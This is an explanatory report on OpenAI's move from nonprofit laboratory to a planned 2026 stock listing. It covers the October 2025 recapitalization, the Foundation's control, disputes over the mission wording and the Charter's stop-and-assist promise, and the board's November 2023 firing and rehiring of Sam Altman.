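# OpenAI's path from nonprofit laboratory to planned stock market listing, and what it did to nonprofit control and the mission

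## The May 2026 reports and the background they assume

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. In October 2025 that arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company.

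On 20 May 2026, news broke that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shetti and Biswas (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a draft prospectus, planned to file it confidentially within weeks, and hoped to list as early as September. Metz and Ghaffary reported similar plans for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO in coming weeks*, and wrote that OpenAI could file that Friday and list in the autumn. On 18 May, a jury had found against Musk, who had sued to undo the company's shift to a for-profit, because he had sued too late.

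All of this came from a few anonymous sources. OpenAI said only that it regularly evaluates its "strategic options", and it did not confirm a filing until 8 June. The September date did not hold, and in August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

The reports gave different valuations of OpenAI, but the two main ones are consistent. Shetti and Biswas reported $852 billion. *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, a New York Times story by Isaac and Metz, gave $730 billion, "not including the latest investment". That investment was $122 billion, which accounts for the difference. The $1 trillion in some headlines was a guess at what the company might be worth once listed.

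The spending figures are harder to reconcile. Isaac and Metz reported that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion over four years, Quartz reported $600 billion over five years on chips and data centers, and Metz and Ghaffary reported commitments of more than $1.4 trillion "in the coming years". These figures probably cover different things. By any of them, though, the company needs far more than the roughly $13 billion it took in during 2025. Since 2019, OpenAI has given the need for capital as the reason for changing its structure.

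### How the reports told the history

The May stories gave little information about who controls OpenAI. Shetti and Biswas did not mention a nonprofit. Metz and Ghaffary came closest to the subject when they reported Musk's complaint that the company had betrayed its mission by becoming a for-profit business. Isaac and Metz gave the most history: the founding in 2015, Musk's exit after a power struggle in 2018, the for-profit company that Altman then attached to the lab, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and Musk's lawsuit in 2024. Two days later, in *The big questions looming over OpenAI's trillion-dollar IPO* for Fortune, Nolan (2026) covered the history in one sentence that skipped from the nonprofit founding to October 2025. She also gave the shareholdings: about 27% for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, and 26% for the Foundation.

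None of these four reports mentioned that the Foundation still controls the company. A reader who knew only about its 26% stake would reasonably take it for a large minority shareholder. The reports also omitted November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then took him back, and the talks with two state attorneys general that shaped the 2025 restructuring. In both cases, people tried to use or protect the nonprofit's powers, so leaving these episodes out makes the path to a listing look smoother than it was.

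The Associated Press's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) did mention control in June, describing the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit". The word "technically" is apt because a nonprofit can have legal power without being able to use it in practice, as happened in November 2023.

Most of the outright mistakes in the retellings come from using the name "OpenAI" for two organisations. The nonprofit founded in 2015 still exists, as the OpenAI Foundation, and it was the for-profit arm underneath it that changed its legal form in 2025. Yet *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an account of the October 2025 deal, described a "transition from nonprofit to for-profit", and Gizmodo wrote of OpenAI's "conversion into a for-profit". The distinction matters because if the nonprofit had become the company, there would be no nonprofit left to control it.

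Isaac and Metz misdated the for-profit company, referring to "the for-profit company that OpenAI created last year", although their own history further down says Altman attached one to the lab years before. Perhaps they meant OpenAI Group, which took its present form in 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Restructuring Makes ChatGPT Maker IPO-Ready, Says CFO* described the for-profit arm as "now a PBC" (public benefit corporation) in May 2025, five months before it became one.

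The label "capped-profit" is also out of date. From 2019, a profit cap limited what investors could earn, and anything above it was to go to the nonprofit. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* correctly calls the arm a capped for-profit business, because it was written while the cap was in force. The cap ended in October 2025, when investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary stock, a step known as the recapitalization.

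### Timeline

- **2015:** Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its announced aim, as quoted in The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT makers OpenAI file to become a public company*, is to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
- **2018:** Musk leaves. OpenAI publishes its Charter, a short statement of principles that contains the definition of AGI given above.
- **2019:** The nonprofit creates a for-profit arm with a profit cap, to help pay for developing its models.
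- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board fires Altman as chief executive. Over 700 employees threaten to quit, and he is back after five days, as recounted in Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI announces a plan to turn the arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI drops the second half of that plan. The nonprofit will stay in control.
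- **October 2025:** The recapitalization goes through. The arm becomes OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation.
- **May 2026:** On the 18th a jury finds that Musk sued too late. On the 20th news organisations report that OpenAI is preparing to file for a listing.
- **June 2026:** On the 8th OpenAI announces that it has filed confidentially.

The June entry gives the date of the announcement because OpenAI's statement, as the Associated Press quoted it, did not date the filing. The Statesman's *Explained* dates the filing to 22 May, the Friday that unnamed sources had given beforehand as the earliest possible day, so it may have reported a forecast as fact.

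### Nonprofits, directors and attorneys general

A nonprofit corporation has directors, staff and bank accounts like any other company, and it may take in more than it spends, but it has no owners. It has no shares, so nobody can sell it or draw a dividend from it, and a charity that closes has to pass its remaining assets to another charitable use. At OpenAI's nonprofit, as at many others, the sitting directors choose new ones, so no outside group can vote the board out.

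This largely explains why OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. A nonprofit can accept gifts and borrow money, but it can't offer investors a share of future gains. A company can, and a nonprofit can control a company. Fortune (2024) attributed the for-profit arm to the high cost of developing AI models.

It also explains why lawyers and regulators took such an interest when OpenAI wanted to change its structure. A charity's property stays committed to its purpose, and if any of it moves to a for-profit company, the charity should get fair value for it. An AI laboratory's valuable property is mostly ideas and software. Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes an early document in which the nonprofit wrote that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". The article notes that the value of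 that property, and which OpenAI entity held it, could become important in a restructuring.

Directors of any corporation owe it fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, loyalty in practice means working for the benefit of the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe loyalty to its charitable purpose. They could vote to withdraw its most lucrative product and still fulfil their duty, if they had good grounds to think this served the purpose. Directors of an ordinary company who did the same would need to explain how it would eventually benefit shareholders.

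State law makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for enforcing the duty. The attorney general can investigate a charity, take its directors to court or negotiate conditions with them. In a company, a shareholder can sue, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to do the same, and OpenAI's are an extreme case because they are all of humanity. Courts generally won't let a member of the public sue a charity merely for straying from its purpose.

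OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states. They have real leverage. When the nonprofit's board decided in May 2025 to stay in control, Altman told employees that the decision followed discussions with both offices, as Fortune (2025) reported. But enforcement depends on an attorney general's willingness to act. An attorney general may have other priorities or settle for less than critics want, and the beneficiaries then have little recourse.

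### What a public benefit corporation must balance

OpenAI Group, by contrast, has shareholders and can pay them dividends. It is a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013 and that OpenAI's rival Anthropic also uses. Delaware's statute requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, said in May 2025 that the new company would have to consider "both shareholders and the mission".

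The statute sets no weights for this balancing. A board could put the public benefit first nearly every time, or let it tip only the closest decisions, and might be within the law either way. Directors need only be informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and avoid choosing something that no person of sound judgment would approve. The form therefore permits directors to put the mission ahead of profit, which takes away a shareholder's easiest complaint, but it does much less to compel them to do so.

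The right to sue over the balancing is also narrow. Only shareholders can sue, and in a private company the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at a valuation of $852 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft easily hold enough. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, apparently does too, since by Nolan's account he has testified that his holdings are worth nearly $30 billion. An ordinary employee with some stock does not hold enough to sue alone, and a member of the public who thinks the company is neglecting its mission cannot sue.

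In a listed company, the threshold for suing drops from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth, if that is less. A listing would therefore let many more shareholders sue, but it's not obvious that this would help the mission. Shareholders can complain that the directors gave too little weight to either the public benefit or the money, and people mostly buy shares to make money.

### What a listing and a confidential filing are

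A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. The company gets access to much more capital, and early investors and employees can sell their shares. In return, the company has to publish its finances regularly. Buyers of ordinary shares can usually vote on who sits on the board, but at OpenAI Group the Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the directors.

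Before listing in the United States, a company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, in a long document called an S-1, which sets out the company's revenue, losses, ownership and risks. In a confidential filing, the company first sends the SEC a draft that the public can't see and revises it in response to the regulator's comments. According to Nolan, the S-1 must be public at least 15 days before the "road show", in which executives pitch the shares to large investors, and the road show usually comes one or two weeks before the listing. Investors, journalists and critics of the restructuring could have as little as about three weeks with the full document before trading starts.

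Filing does not commit a company to going public. OpenAI said in a June statement that it had not decided on timing, that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", and that the paperwork gave it the option to list sooner.

If the listing happens, OpenAI will have a charity's board with a duty to the mission, a company's board with a duty to balance the mission against other things, shareholders who mostly want a return, and two attorneys general with a say over the charity. They will not always agree, so it matters, as it has throughout OpenAI's history, who can overrule whom and for what purpose. A board with the last word protects the mission only if its duty is to the mission and it is willing to act on that duty.

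## What the mission says and how its wording changed

OpenAI has worded its mission in several ways since 2015, and what a duty to the mission requires depends on the wording. All the versions express a hope that advanced AI will benefit people broadly. They differ in whether OpenAI has to build that AI itself, whether they mention safety, and how a court could use them.

| Text | Date | Words that set it apart | Legal force |
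|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, first version | 8 December 2015 | "open source technology for the public benefit" | Bound the nonprofit until the 2020 amendment |
| Founding announcement | 11 December 2015 | "digital intelligence"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | None by itself |
| Charter | 2018 | "artificial general intelligence"; "all of humanity" | A published policy, which OpenAI promised two attorneys general in 2025 to keep publishing |
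| Nonprofit's certificate, amended | 23 April 2020 | AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Binds the nonprofit |
| Tax returns for 2016 to 2020 | Yearly | "help the world build safe AI technology" | A description that the tax authority can check conduct against |
| Tax return for 2021 | Yearly | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | Same |
| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | Yearly | "safely benefits humanity" | Same |
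| Tax return for 2024 | Public since November 2025 | AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Same |
| OpenAI Group's certificate | 28 October 2025 | Same mission as the nonprofit's | Binds the directors, who must usually weigh shareholders' interests too |

### The certificate and the other texts

The nonprofit's first certificate of incorporation created the organization and limited what it could do. It is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's charity registry. The certificate gave the nonprofit the purpose of funding "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, said the nonprofit would seek to open source that technology "when applicable", and ruled out "the private gain of any person". It did not mention AGI or safety.

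The sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity appeared in the Charter in 2018. OpenAI added it to the certificate on 23 April 2020, according to Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which law professors, former OpenAI employees and nonprofits urged the attorneys general to stop the restructuring. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers wrote that the founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". The legal text of 2015 was instead about funding research and sharing the results, though the lawyers may have fairly described what the founders wanted.

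The certificate matters most because the nonprofit has no power to act against it. *Not for Private Gain* cited a 1991 Delaware ruling under which an act that clearly threatens a charity's stated purpose is outside the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approved it. Delaware judges follow the plain meaning of a certificate and consider other evidence only if the wording is ambiguous. California judges are somewhat more willing to consider such evidence. The founding announcement and the Charter could therefore help settle what an unclear certificate means, although neither is binding on its own.

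The directors could also change the certificate. The bylaws OpenAI filed with the registration form made them the nonprofit's only members, so they alone voted on amendments, with the attorneys general as the outside check.

In October 2025 OpenAI Group got its own purpose clause. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the two agreements that set conditions for the recapitalization, OpenAI agreed that the company's mission would be "identical" to the nonprofit's and that the nonprofit's mission, "as currently codified" in its certificate, would remain. OpenAI Group cannot amend its clause without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change.

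The shared sentence has less force in the company, whose directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. OpenAI's descriptions of how the mission relates to profit have changed accordingly. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement with investors, put the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account, says the new form ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". The newer wording doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

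### The Charter and the stop-and-assist promise

The Charter is the fullest explanation OpenAI has given of how it means to pursue the mission. It has four principles:

- Broadly distributed benefits: OpenAI will use any influence it has over AGI for the benefit of all, and avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as one to humanity.
- Long-term safety: OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage other developers to adopt it.
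- Technical leadership: OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.
- Cooperative orientation: OpenAI will work with other institutions and provide public goods. In 2018 that included publishing most of its research, although it already expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

Technical leadership and long-term safety conflict, since a laboratory that has to stay ahead has a reason to hurry. The Charter addresses this with a promise, often called stop-and-assist, that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

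This is an unusual promise for a company to make, and most boards would find it hard to explain to shareholders. Not for Private Gain noted that Altman has cited the freedom to act on it as an advantage of nonprofit control. But the promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is ahead. It also works poorly in a close race. If two laboratories are level, neither is clearly about to build AGI first, so each could keep competing in good conscience, which is what the promise was meant to prevent.

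In April 2025 the critics asked whether OpenAI considered the other leading AI companies out of line with its mission, and why. In September 2026 Not for Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to confirm the promise and describe any preparations for keeping it. OpenAI had apparently published no procedure for doing so in the eight years since it made the promise.

The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to "publish" the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) words this more firmly, with the company's commitment including "using the principles" to execute the mission. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions".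 The critics welcomed it too, but added that the stop-and-assist promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate, and it isn't.

This matters because directors have to obey a certificate, and because a certificate is harder to change. In May 2025, Not for Private Gain had warned that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate gave them one. An article in Tech Policy Press had urged OpenAI to define safety and broad benefit in the certificate, because the public filing would make the commitments "public and durable". (The article called the certificate a "charter", as lawyers do.) OpenAI's own Charter is a page on its website. The California Attorney General required the Foundation's approval or advance notice for some changes, but not for revising that page. The attorney general could still go to court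 if OpenAI took the page down, and could perhaps argue that ignoring the principles breaks the agreement, but that is a weaker position than having a rule that the directors must follow.

OpenAI's 2026 page *Our approach to public policy* lists newer principles that guide how it builds AI, including democratization, empowerment, prosperity and resilience. Democratization covers much the same ground as the Charter's line about concentrated power. None of the four obviously covers stepping aside in favour of a rival.

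### The dispute over "safely"

In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofits, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. His article appeared in The Week as *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), and elsewhere. Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) repeated the charge and tied the deletion to the restructuring. By that autumn *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the restructuring agreements, had listed the charge as "removed safety from its mission".

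US charities file a tax return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, which includes a brief description of their mission or main activities. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied out the OpenAI nonprofit's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. OpenAI first removed a promise of openness, dropping the sentence about sharing "plans and capabilities" from the 2018 return. In 2021 it no longer said it wanted to "help the world build" safe AI, and instead made developing it its own goal. It added the word "safely" only in 2022, kept it for 2023, and removed it from the return for 2024 along with nearly everything else in the description.

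Gioino was therefore wrong to write that every earlier filing had contained "safely". The headline count is also wrong, since the article lists six versions, which makes five changes. But correcting these errors does little to help OpenAI, because every return up to 2023 contained the phrase "safe AI technology" and the 2024 return has no reference to safety. The 2024 return also dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had stayed in the returns for years after the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm.

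None of this conflicts with the agreement that the mission in the certificate would stay as it was, because the tax return states the mission separately. Its new wording is the sentence OpenAI had used in the Charter since 2018 and in the certificate since 2020. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, which an officer signed in November 2021, still gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence", a year and a half after the certificate had changed to AGI. OpenAI did drop "safely" from its tax return, but it is misleading to say that the restructuring took safety out of the mission that binds the board.

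The timing still looks bad. The return covers 2024 but became public in November 2025, just after the recapitalization. OpenAI was also free to choose how it described its mission on the form, and it chose a sentence that doesn't mention safety. That wording matters. Willison pointed out that the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption, and Ebrahim, in the version on The Fletcher School's site, described the forms as a way for nonprofits to signal their missions to the world.

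Before the Fortune article appeared, OpenAI had addressed the change in its announcement of the restructuring, which Gioino quoted. OpenAI said it had "rephrased" the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and share the benefits. It said the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". OpenAI had also said in May 2025 that "our mission remains the same", and the record supports that claim as far as the certificate is concerned.

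Ebrahim's better argument, which doesn't depend on the date of the change, is that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor OpenAI Group's explicitly mentions it. Two facts partly answer this argument. The mission-only rule in OpenAI Group's certificate does mention safety and security. And the Delaware Department of Justice, which can take the nonprofit to court, described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI and called it a "public safety mission".

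The mission-only rule, however, requires directors to judge safety questions by whether AGI will benefit all of humanity. An AGI that caused a catastrophe would plainly fail that test, but smaller harms are less clear. OpenAI faces lawsuits that blame its products for deaths, and a director could believe that a product had injured some users but still benefited humanity on the whole. An explicit promise to act safely would have made that position harder to defend.

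### Whether selling useful AI tools serves the mission

OpenAI's statements of 2025 and 2026 increasingly describe its products as a way of carrying out its mission. In the May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that it "continued to deliver on its mission through freely available intelligence", and said that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT. It also listed an AI tutor made with the nonprofit Khan Academy and a tool for blind people made with the startup Be My Eyes. In a March 2025 policy submission, it had restated the mission as ensuring that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone", using "AI" instead of "AGI".

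Altman took this further in a blog post on 8 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing. He described a "third phase" in which OpenAI would shift its attention from research and products to the wider economy. He wrote that the central question was how to get the benefits of advanced AI to everyone, which meant making it "abundant, affordable, safe, useful, and easy enough" to use.

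There is a reasonable case for this view. For AI to benefit all of humanity, somebody has to distribute the benefits, and a free chatbot reaches people a research paper never would. Sales also pay for the computing power that technical leadership requires. The Charter gives the view some support too. In it, OpenAI expected AI to have a broad impact before AGI and said it would try to lead in areas "directly aligned" with its mission.

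Not for Private Gain objected that if OpenAI pursues its mission mainly by making useful tools, the mission no longer distinguishes it from an ordinary AI company. This seems right. Google also offers a free chatbot, and almost any software company could call its customers beneficiaries. The board also couldn't use the mission as a reason to refuse a sale, since every sale would advance it.

Access to a tool is also narrower than benefit from AGI. Counting users leaves out people who lose their jobs because others use ChatGPT, and they are part of humanity too. Altman's list does include "safe", but as one of five qualities, next to "affordable" and "easy". The order of words in a blog post may mean little, but a product can be cheap, popular and useful and still bring risks that a board with a duty to the mission ought to refuse. Selling tools serves the mission when the board is willing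 to give up sales for it, and usage figures don't measure that willingness.

### Whether the mission could require OpenAI not to build AGI

The mission stated in the certificate is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The Charter says OpenAI will try to build AGI directly but will also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Greg Brockman said in a 2019 interview, which Not for Private Gain quoted, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." The critics concluded that building AGI is one means to the mission, and that the board must stop trying to build AGI if doing so no longer serves the mission. After the restructuring, Not for Private Gain went further and argued that in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete.

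OpenAI has often worded the mission in ways that make this conclusion harder to reach. The 2020 tax return describes it, outside the mission box, as "the development of" AGI that benefits humanity. The mission lines for 2021 to 2023 use "build". In the May 2025 letter, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence correctly, but a few pages later gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Stopping development would mean failing at a mission to develop AGI, though it might fulfil a mission to ensure a good outcome. The tax return that critics attacked for dropping "safely" also dropped "build", which moved the wording closer to the critics' own reading.

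In a 2023 post, OpenAI used the same mission sentence but defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while the Charter's definition is about economically valuable work. A system might meet one definition and not the other, so the choice of definition could affect when a rival counts as close to AGI.

OpenAI's practical argument is that if it didn't build AGI, worse organizations would control it. In the 2025 letter, its lawyers warned that companies without a charitable mission could end up controlling AGI, and named xAI, Meta and Google as competitors. If every likely winner is worse than OpenAI, the mission requires OpenAI to keep building. The Charter's insistence on technical leadership also supports that conclusion.

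Not for Private Gain replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI gets there first. It doubted that assumption, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to reserve a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for a safety team. The critics thought OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly because of the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the plan at the time would have removed from the business. They also addressed the worry about China, saying that if an American company had to be first, OpenAI could help another one.

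Anthropic is a more plausible candidate than Meta for the kind of project the Charter describes, because former OpenAI employees founded it largely out of concern about safety. The Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether it qualifies. The wording of the certificate would support a director who concluded that OpenAI should stop, but that director would still need to persuade a majority of the board.

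## Nonprofit control from 2019 to 2023 and the firing of Sam Altman

A majority of the nonprofit's board had the formal power to change OpenAI's direction, and from 2019 that power covered a business as well as a charity. On a Friday in November 2023, four of the six directors tried to use it by firing Altman. By the following Wednesday, he was on his way back and three of the four were leaving the board. Whether the nonprofit really controlled the company depends a good deal on how one explains these events.

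### Why OpenAI opened a for-profit arm

When OpenAI announced the new arm in March 2019, the main reason it gave was the need for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). It said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to scale up much faster than originally planned. It employed about 100 people at the time and expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Fortune (2019) noted that OpenAI was also at a disadvantage because many rival laboratories belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for server time. The new arm could also attract staff with "startup-like equity".

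Donations were not going to cover this. Musk, the largest early donor, cut his support in early 2018, when he left the board. Fortune reported that the nonprofit had a $1 billion endowment, but much of that seems to have been pledged rather than given. Altman testified that Musk never fulfilled a $1 billion pledge and supplied 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

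Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that commercial products needed so much computing but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She has a point if the mission can be achieved with somebody else building AGI, but a weaker one if, as the Charter states, OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to have much influence.

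In 2019, OpenAI also planned to concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought customers, much larger investments and high computing costs. The board kept the same formal powers, but many more people could now make it harder for the board to use them.

### How control worked on paper

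The for-profit arm began as a limited partnership. Investors and employees were the limited partners, who put in money or work and shared the gains. The nonprofit was the general partner, which managed the business. By 2023 the structure had more layers. The nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled both the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, and a holding company for employees and investors.

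The nonprofit controlled the business without owning most of it. Not for Private Gain, relying on reporting from 2023, put the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, on top of its right to everything above the profit cap. It still described the nonprofit's control as "management-level", because the nonprofit could direct the business itself, not just vote on who sat on its board.

Every investor, and every employee with a stake, signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a big purple box at the front of the paperwork. The holding company's 2023 agreement with its members added that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash into research without owing them anything. ProMarket noted that the investor agreements advised people to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

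These warnings had legal effect. Not for Private Gain explained that OpenAI had used a contract to create the duty to put the mission first. An investor who had signed that contract would have struggled to complain in court that the board had sacrificed profits to the mission.

OpenAI also limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But ProMarket pointed out that OpenAI counted directors as "independent" if they had no equity in the for-profit arm, even if they had other business ties to OpenAI.

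OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, as reported in The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. They could do so at any time, with or without cause, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a Wired article. The board had eight members in March 2019. Departures had reduced it to six by November 2023, so four directors could remove the chief executive or another director.

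Microsoft had none of these powers. Its investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, but according to The Fletcher School's account, it got no seat on the nonprofit's board. However, Jeremy Kahn in Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centers to train and run its models. He argued that OpenAI was in effect handing Microsoft control by relying on it for most of its cash and computing.

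### Legal control and effective control

By "control", the bylaws mean legal control, which is the power to make decisions that the law recognises as the organisation's own. Kahn means effective control, which is the ability to make those decisions hold when the people needed to carry them out object. For example, staff can quit, investors can withhold money and suppliers can stop supplying.

In an ordinary company, the people who provide the money usually also elect the directors. OpenAI deliberately separated funding from control in 2019 so that investors could not push the board off its mission. Investors could not elect directors, but they still had leverage. According to Fortune (2023), they could apply public or private pressure, pull future funding if their contracts allowed it and, in Microsoft's case, withhold computing power.

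Altman presented the board's legal power to fire him as a real safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told an interviewer in June 2023. The board fired him that November.

### The five days in November 2023

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to remove him, as had three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, hadn't known about the meeting. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

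In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said it fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. It gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job at the company, and he quit within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. Several senior researchers also resigned.

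On Saturday 18 November, investors including Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return, and the directors began to discuss it. A memo to staff that day attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications", according to Fortune (2023). This explanation probably made things worse by making the firing look like an overreaction.

During the crisis the directors also met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive turned the proposal down. OpenAI had already said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

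On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, wanted Altman back. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. Other OpenAI employees could join them, and Microsoft would match their pay. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had made the offer to prevent OpenAI from imploding and to protect Microsoft's investment, Luciano-Adams reported. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They included Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier.

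The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the firing put the sale at risk. It's hard to tell how far they signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or out of fear for the company. Sutskever said he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. According to the account that SarkariForms carried, Campbell signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. We can't infer much about the other 743 signatories from these two, but evidently not everyone who signed was endorsing Altman.

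**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** The two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and a new board of three took over, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at this stage, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. In messages to staff published by OpenAI, Taylor confirmed that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman wrote that the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer.

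Legally, nobody overruled the board. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer at the trial, Altman clarified that the outgoing directors had used their legal power to fire him, rehire him and appoint their successors. But Luciano-Adams reported that Altman's conditions for returning had included the old board's removal and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval.

### The review of March 2024

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The summary that OpenAI released in March 2024 contained something for each side:

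- The board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman, and its public statement had accurately given its reasons.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The cause was a loss of trust. The directors had not acted out of worry about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers.
- The directors had moved fast, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company.

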